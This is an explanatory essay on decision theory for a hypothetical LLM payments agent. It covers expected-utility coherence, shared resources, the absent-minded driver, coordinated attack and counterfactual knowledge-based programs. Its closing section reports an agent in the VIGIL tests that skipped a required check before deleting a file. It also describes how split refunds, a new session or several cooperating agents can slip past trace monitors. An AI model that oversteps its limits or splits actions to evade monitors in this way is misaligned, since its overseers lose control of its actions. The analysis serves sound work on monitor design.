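Current models may be inconsistent because they aren't capable enough. A well-known argument holds that more capable agents will become more like expected-utility maximisers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit an expected-utility function if they meet certain conditions. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists four of these conditions, including that the agent can compare any two gambles, that its preferences contain no cycles, and that its choice between two gambles depends only on how they differ.

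According to the argument, an agent that violates such conditions can also lose out for no benefit. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge it a small fee for each swap until it has what it started with and less money. A capable agent or its developers would notice this and change its preferences.

*Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*, an online essay, questions whether this is true of all capable minds. It compares the theorems to physics problems that assume no friction. Its possible counterexample is an economy, which has no fixed utility function because money and influence move between people with different goals. Suppose some people care a lot about preparing for a flood. If a flood becomes possible, they spend money preparing and have less influence if it never comes. The chance of a flood therefore changes the economy's preferences in the case where no flood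 comes, which violates the last of the three conditions above. Yet economies become better at achieving things. The essay acknowledges that the example is incomplete because it has no mathematical account of how an economy protects itself from theft or invasion.

One participant in the discussion argues that, other things equal, agents caring only about the distant future will affect it more than agents that also care about something else. That is nearly true by definition, but those other concerns may not disappear as an agent becomes more capable. The same participant points out that an agent that cares about following a norm has a reason not to change itself into one that doesn't. If so, a norm such as "never refund without evidence" could survive in a very capable agent.

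The essay also suggests that LLMs may act like utility maximisers because people have predicted that they will. If so, evidence that larger models are more coherent would not show that every capable mind develops this way. The trader argument is most convincing where someone can exploit an agent repeatedly. It gives less reason to expect one utility function to govern everything an agent does, and an agent may instead follow a collection of situation-dependent rules, as shard theory proposes.

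### Fixed rules or utilities

The payments company must decide whether to give its agent thresholds or losses. Fixed thresholds are predictable and easy to check, because staff can work out what the agent should do from its credence alone and an auditor has only two switching points to find. If the agent works from losses, the auditor must test it at many stakes, and the agent may find an action that its designers never considered.

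But a fixed rule can become outdated without warning, and dishonest customers can exploit its predictability. If the agent refunds any charge at a credence above 0.98, these customers gain most by inventing large charges. For a charge ten times the usual size, a refund at a credence of 0.985 would lose 15 on average, while a check would cost 2.

The two approaches are compatible in stable conditions. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that an agent can maximise expected utility without calculating it. Habits, plans and obedience to orders may all achieve this with little effort. At the original costs and a credence of 0.985, the payments agent loses 1.5 on average from a refund and 2 from a check. If working this out added more than 0.5 to the loss, the agent would do better to pick either action at once. A good rule lets the agent skip the calculation until the stakes change.

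The company could therefore keep the losses in its specification and have ordinary software recalculate the thresholds whenever a cost changes. The agent would still follow a simple rule, and an auditor could check the arithmetic separately from the agent's behaviour. The company should supply the losses instead of asking a model to estimate them. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk et al., 2026) tested six LLMs' numerical judgments of people's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could explain.

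## When the current belief does not settle the action

Even if the company recalculates its thresholds whenever a cost changes, they still treat each complaint separately. Sometimes the agent can't choose well that way. Behaviour is non-local if the right action depends on more than the agent's current belief about the case before it. This can happen for four reasons:

- **Shared resources:** using something on one case leaves less of it for the others.
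- **Earlier commitments:** the agent has promised something that its present beliefs would not lead it to do.
- **Other agents:** the right action depends on what they will do, which may depend on what they expect from this agent.
- **Evaluation of a whole policy:** the best policy does not always consist of the act that looks best each time.

### One check for two customers

Suppose the payments agent can query the ledger only once more today, and two complaints are open. Its credence in a duplicate is 0.5 for the first customer and 0.8 for the second.

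| Expected loss | First customer (0.5) | Second customer (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 50 | 20 |
| Refuse | 10 | 16 |
| Check | 2 | 2 |
| Saved by a check | 8 | 14 |

The agent should check the second charge and refuse the first customer, for a total expected loss of 12. Checking the first charge and refusing the second customer would raise the expected loss to 18. But the credence of 0.5 for the first complaint is within the range from 0.10 to 0.98, where a check is normally best, so an auditor who saw only that complaint would record the refusal as a mistake.

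If the second credence were 0.3, checking the second customer's charge would save only 4, and the first customer should get the check. Whether the first customer gets a check therefore depends on evidence about a stranger's charge. A company might find this unfair and prefer to serve customers in order, at an extra expected loss of 6.

The second complaint may not have arrived yet. If the agent expects it with probability q, saving the check is worth 14q and using the check now is worth 8, so the agent should save it if q is above about 0.57. Two agents with the same evidence about the first charge should therefore act differently if only one works on a day busy enough to put q above that threshold.

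### A promise to the first customer

Now suppose the agent has promised the first customer that it will read the ledger today. When the second complaint arrives, moving the check would still save 6. The agent should keep its promise if breaking it would cost more than 6, and otherwise move the check. An auditor who knows both credences and the number of checks left can't tell which action is right without also knowing about the promise.

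A single broken promise may do little harm, but customers who learn that the agent drops promises whenever something better comes up will stop relying on them. The company therefore has to compare a policy of keeping promises with a policy of reconsidering them, instead of judging each promise separately. Reconsidering every time may lose the company more than it saves.

### A larger belief state

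One reply is that all of this is still local. The number of checks left, the other complaints and the promise are facts about the world, so the agent's belief state can include them. Its action then depends only on its belief state, as in a POMDP.

This reply is correct and useful for the shared check. Using the check on the first customer gives up a saving of 14, so its full cost is 2 + 14 = 16. By the formulas for changing costs, the agent should then refuse below 0.80 and refund above 0.84. Adding the current full cost of a check to the rule makes it local again, so the agent does not need the details of the second complaint.

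But the state grows quickly if designers add everything that might matter. With ten open complaints and only nine levels of credence for each, there are 43,758 combinations, even if the order of the complaints makes no difference. Testing each combination 100 times would take over four million runs.

In the extreme case, where the state contains the whole history, calling a policy "belief-conditioned" rules nothing out. Every agent whose choices depend only on its transcript has such a policy, including one that refunds after an even number of messages and refuses after an odd number. Auditors would also have nothing to compare, because two different transcripts would never count as the same state. They also could not change one belief while holding the rest of the state fixed, because the edit would itself be part of the history.

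Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, call the part of an agent's history that determines its knowledge its "view", and treat the choice of view as dependent on the purpose. The complete history makes the finest possible distinctions, which suits impossibility proofs, because agents that can't do a task with their complete histories can't do it at all. At the other extreme, an agent has the same view at all times and knows only what is always true. A specification needs a view between these extremes, and the designer has to justify each addition to it. The payments agent's state should include the price of a check but not the number of messages, because only the price affects the best action.

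### The absent-minded driver

A larger state doesn't help if the agent can't retain the missing fact. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver planning his trip home from a bar. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (4), and if he passes both he spends the night at a motel (1). The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

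Since he can't tell the junctions apart, he has to follow the same rule at both. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each junction, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

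Now suppose he follows this plan and arrives at a junction. He reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Of all his arrivals at a junction, the share at the first is therefore 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6, and Piccione and Rubinstein take this to be his credence that he is there. If he reconsiders his plan for this junction and any later one, it is worth

0.6 · (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 · (4 − 3p)

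The second term covers the case where he is already at the second junction, where he gets 4 if he exits and 1 if he doesn't. The table compares the two calculations.

| Probability of continuing | Value at the bar | Value at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| 4/9 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1.80 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.60 |

At the junction, the driver seems to gain 0.20 by reducing p from 2/3 to 1/3. But he has learned nothing, since he knew at the bar that he would reach a junction, and his preferences haven't changed. Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between the principle of keeping to a good plan until new information or new preferences give a reason to change it and the principle of maximising expected utility, given one's current beliefs, whenever one acts.

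### The dispute about the junction

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry accept that the driver's considerations differ at the two stages but deny any inconsistency. In their view, a driver at one junction can decide only what to do there, not what he does at the other junction, although he knows that the same reasoning will apply there.

To see what follows, we can keep the credence of 0.6 and fix the probability of continuing at the other junction at 2/3:

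- If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second, so exiting is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
- If he continues now from the first junction, he later exits with probability 1/3 and continues with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3 + 2/3 = 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. This holds only if he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction. If he expected to continue less often there, continuing now would be better, and if he expected to continue more often, exiting would be better. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion paper, states that any decision that is optimal at the planning stage is also optimal at the time of action.

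Piccione and Rubinstein replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). They agreed that the assumption is plausible but saw no reason to make it the only possible one. They argued that the driver need not treat a change of mind as a one-off event, because he will face identical circumstances at the next junction. If he instead assumes that whatever he picks now will also apply later, the only plan he never wants to revise is to exit with probability 5/9, which is worth only 1.19 when evaluated at the bar.

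Piccione and Rubinstein also disagree with Halpern about what the driver should believe. Halpern proposes that a driver who reconsiders should assume he is at the first junction. His credence that he is there is then 1 instead of 0.6, both columns of the table are the same, and he keeps his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the driver might confirm his plan at the first junction and reconsider it again at the second, so he can't rule out being at the second.

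For software, the answer depends on what the agent's decision changes. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a program that computes the driver's strategy at each junction, then lets him either carry out the result or replace the program with one that continues with some other probability from then on. An LLM agent that only chooses its next tool call is in the position that Aumann and colleagues describe. An agent that can rewrite a memory file that guides its later choices is closer to the driver who can replace the program.

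Whoever writes the policy, however, is in the position of the driver at the bar, planning before the trip. If the driver always accepted a replacement that continues with probability 1/3, he would accept it at the first junction and average 1 per trip instead of 1.33. A company that cares about its average result should therefore set the probability of continuing at 2/3 and not let the agent change it during the trip.

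An audit of a single decision can't verify this specification. Under the best plan, both acts are worth 1.6 at the junction, so the belief-action gap is zero whichever the driver chooses. To tell whether he follows the plan, an auditor has to check how often he chooses each act over many trips. Compaction can likewise leave an LLM agent unable to tell which step it is on, and numbering its steps is then a better remedy than choosing at random.

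An agent that remembers its plan can sometimes also work out an observation it has forgotten, so a note of the plan can replace a note of the observation. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs*, by Halpern and Moses, discusses another example from Piccione and Rubinstein, in which a player sees a random move to the left or right and then chooses whether to stop or continue. A player that continues must later match the move, which it has by then forgotten. If it remembers that it planned to continue only after "right", it can infer that the move was to the right.

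### When others predict the policy

The driver's two decisions are linked because the same mind makes both without remembering the first. *Absent minded driver dilemma*, a page on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this link with Newcomb-like problems, in which an outside predictor responds to what it expects the agent to choose.

Customers can act as the predictor. Suppose that for a certain type of complaint the payments agent has a credence of 0.99 in a duplicate. A refund loses 1 on average and a check loses 2, so the agent never checks. Dishonest customers notice and send more false complaints of this type, until only 95% are genuine and each refund loses 5 on average. The agent then starts checking, the dishonest customers stop, and the credence returns to 0.99.

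If randomly checking half of these complaints deters false ones, the company loses only 1.5 per complaint. But the agent's belief about a single complaint never justifies checking it, because at 0.99 a refund is always better. The checks are worthwhile only as part of a policy that customers know about.

### Coordinated attack

With several agents, it may not be enough for each to know all the relevant facts. In the coordinated attack problem, which Halpern and Moses analyse, two generals are camped on opposite hills. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. Neither will attack without being sure that the other will. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

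General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows about the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so A won't attack. B sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives. A now knows that B knows, but B doesn't know that the acknowledgement arrived, and so can't be sure that A will attack. If A acknowledges B's message in turn, A has the same doubt about B. Each message adds at most one level of knowledge.

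No number of messages is enough. Suppose there were a smallest number that worked. The general who sent the last message would attack without knowing whether it had arrived, so the other general would have to attack even if it hadn't. The last message would then be unnecessary, and a smaller number would work. Repeating this reasoning leads to zero messages, and with no messages the generals have no plan to attack.

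Halpern and Moses explain the result through common knowledge. With E for "everyone in the group knows", a fact φ is common knowledge if

Eφ ∧ EEφ ∧ EEEφ ∧ …

holds without end. They prove that generals who follow a correct protocol have common knowledge of the attack whenever they attack. They also prove that where any message may fail to arrive, communication can't make anything common knowledge that would not have been so without it. The only correct protocols are therefore ones under which nobody ever attacks.

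The payments agent would have this problem if it and a bank's agent had to release money at exactly the same moment while communicating over an unreliable connection. Both could be certain the charge was a duplicate, and certain that the other was certain, and still be unable to act safely.

In practice, designers can usually weaken the requirement. Under suitable assumptions about how often messages arrive, a protocol can ensure that if one side acts, the other very probably does too. Some tasks need only a few levels of "everyone knows". The muddy children puzzle needs k levels when there are k muddy children, and the father's announcement provides the last one. Another option is a shared record. Halpern and Moses point out that if all the agents' knowledge depends only on a common memory, whatever one agent knows is common knowledge. Most LLM agents don't meet this condition even if they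 share a database, because each acts on its own transcript, which may contain an old copy of the record.

A guard can also test what another agent knows. In *Knowing How to Plan*, Li and Wang (2021) study plans with guards such as "if you know that the other agent doesn't know φ". They give the example of two doctors, neither of whom can cure a patient alone. The first can order a scan, and only the second can interpret it and choose the treatment. The first doctor doesn't know how to cure the patient, but knows how to ensure that the second doctor knows how. An algorithm can check statements like this in polynomial time if the agents have perfect recall and the model is finite. The time depends on the number of situations in the model, which can be enormous for a realistic task.

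### Guards about what would happen otherwise

Agents that share a task often need to consider what would happen if they did nothing. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Global Function Computation* (2007) describes a network in which agents pass new information to their neighbours. To save messages, an agent should not send information that its neighbour will eventually get anyway. The obvious rule is to send information unless the agent knows that its neighbour will eventually know it.

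If messages always arrive and nobody else is going to tell the neighbour, this rule has no implementation, because sending the message makes the guard false and not sending it makes the guard true. The rule about reminding the finance team has no implementation for the same reason.

Halpern and Moses proposed counterfactual guards for such cases in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*. The new guard tests whether the neighbour would eventually know if the agent did not send the message. When nobody else will tell the neighbour, the answer is no even when the agent decides to send, which removes the contradiction.

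Counterfactual guards make the program harder to interpret. Ordinary knowledge guards refer only to runs that the program can produce, but a counterfactual guard also refers to runs in which the agent disobeys the program. With those runs included, an agent may no longer know that it follows its own program, because it might have the same local state in a run where it sends a message and in one where it doesn't. The remedy is to test for belief instead of knowledge, and to give probability 0 to the runs in which agents disobey. The agent then believes with probability 1 that it will do what the program requires, but can still consider the alternative.

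Someone must also decide what else changes in the alternative run. In their work on games, Halpern and Moses change one of the agent's actions and keep the other players' strategies fixed. They describe this both as a change at one local state and as a single deviation. These are the same for most agents, but the absent-minded driver is in the same local state at both junctions. A change at that local state affects the action at both junctions, while a single deviation affects it at only one, so the dispute about the driver would arise again within the guard.

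### Equilibria as programs

Halpern and Moses use counterfactual guards to write rational choice itself as a knowledge-based program. For each strategy S open to player i, the program has the line

if Bᵢ(doᵢ(S) ∧ ∀x(EUᵢ = x ⇒ ⋀_S′ (doᵢ(S′) ▷ EUᵢ ≤ x))) then S

where ▷ means "if the first were the case, the second would be". In words, if the player believes that it is about to follow S, and that no other strategy would give it a higher expected utility, it should follow S.

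When every player runs this program, the result is an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody expects to gain by changing strategy. Which kind it is depends on the setting:

| What the players believe about one another's strategies at the start | Result |
|---|---|
| They share the same probabilities, and the strategies are independent | Nash equilibrium |
| They share the same probabilities, and the strategies may be correlated | Correlated equilibrium |
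| Each may have different probabilities | Rationalisable strategies (best responses to some belief about others who also respond well) |

For example, two payments agents that handle the same complaint could each do a careful check or rely on the other's. If we rename the moves in one of Halpern and Moses' games, the payoffs are:

| | Second agent checks | Second agent relies |
|---|---|---|
| First agent checks | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
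| First agent relies | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both agents choose at random with equal probabilities, they are in a Nash equilibrium, and each expects 2. A trusted scheduler can improve on this. It picks one of the three cells other than "both rely", with equal probabilities, and privately tells each agent only its own action. Each then expects 8/3, or about 2.67, and neither gains by disobeying. An agent told to check considers it equally likely that the other will check or rely, so it expects 2 whether it obeys or not. An agent told to rely knows that the other will check, so it gets 4 if it obeys and 3 if it doesn't.

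The scheduler changes how the two agents' strategies are related, but not the complaint, the payoffs or the program. No credence about the charge itself contains information about that relation.

The program's version for games with several moves is harder to satisfy, because each player has to respond well even at points the equilibrium never reaches. Halpern and Moses achieve this by giving every possible history a positive probability, even if infinitely small. Auditors have a similar problem with logs. If customers never appeal because they expect the agent to refuse, the logs can't show how the agent would handle an appeal, so the auditor has to create one.

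Counterfactual guards therefore let a designer state that an agent should do its best given what others do, without listing the right action for every combination of their actions. But such a program, like a game, may have no solution or several. Suppose the company's agent and the bank's agent each follow the rule "refund if the customer would otherwise not get the money back". One solution is for the company to refund and the bank to do nothing, and another is the reverse. The rule doesn't determine which agent refunds, and if each expects the other to do it, the customer gets nothing.

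To analyse such rules by computer, Huang and van der Meyden make each agent's strategy part of the global state. Their logic can then express what an agent would know if it took account of its own strategy or another agent's. This also enlarges the state, and the addition is informative because the question is about strategies. The designer still has to supply the possible strategies, which is difficult when the other agents are language models or people.

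### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

An LLM agent can also break a rule through a series of steps that are each acceptable on their own. In the 2026 tests of VIGIL, an agent's script archived a file and deleted the original, both of which were allowed, but skipped the required check in between. Skipping the check made the deletion unacceptable, however confident the agent was that the archive was sound.

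The payments agent could do something similar with refunds. Suppose a person must approve refunds totaling more than $500 to one customer. The agent finds six duplicate $100 charges to a customer, reads the ledger each time and refunds them one by one. Each refund is correct given what the agent knows about the charge, but together they total $600, which required approval.

Rules over whole traces, such as VIGIL's, partly solve this problem. They can require an archive check before a deletion, and a monitor that keeps a running total can block the sixth refund. They work because they add only the few past events that matter to the state.

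But a monitor that blocks the first forbidden step may act too late. Suppose the agent must write to a customer within three events of a refund, and must not write to anyone whose account has a fraud alert until a person clears it. The agent issues a refund, and then an alert arrives. If nobody clears the alert in time, the agent has to break one of the two rules. It could have avoided this only by holding back the refund, but issuing it broke no rule at the time. To prevent such conflicts, the monitor would have to look ahead at what could still happen, or the company would have to write an exception.

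A monitor can also miss a violation that is split across traces. If the agent issues three of the six refunds today and three tomorrow in a new session, a monitor that starts a new total for each session will allow them all. The same problem arises when agents share work. In the attack on Hugging Face, no single agent's trace contained the whole attack. A monitor for a group of agents needs a combined trace, with the events in a reliable order.

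Even a complete trace of tool calls doesn't show whether the agent used a shared resource well. A monitor can enforce the limit of one ledger query by blocking a second. To ensure that the agent uses its query on the customer for whom its credence is 0.8, the monitor would also need both credences and the company's losses, which the trace doesn't include.
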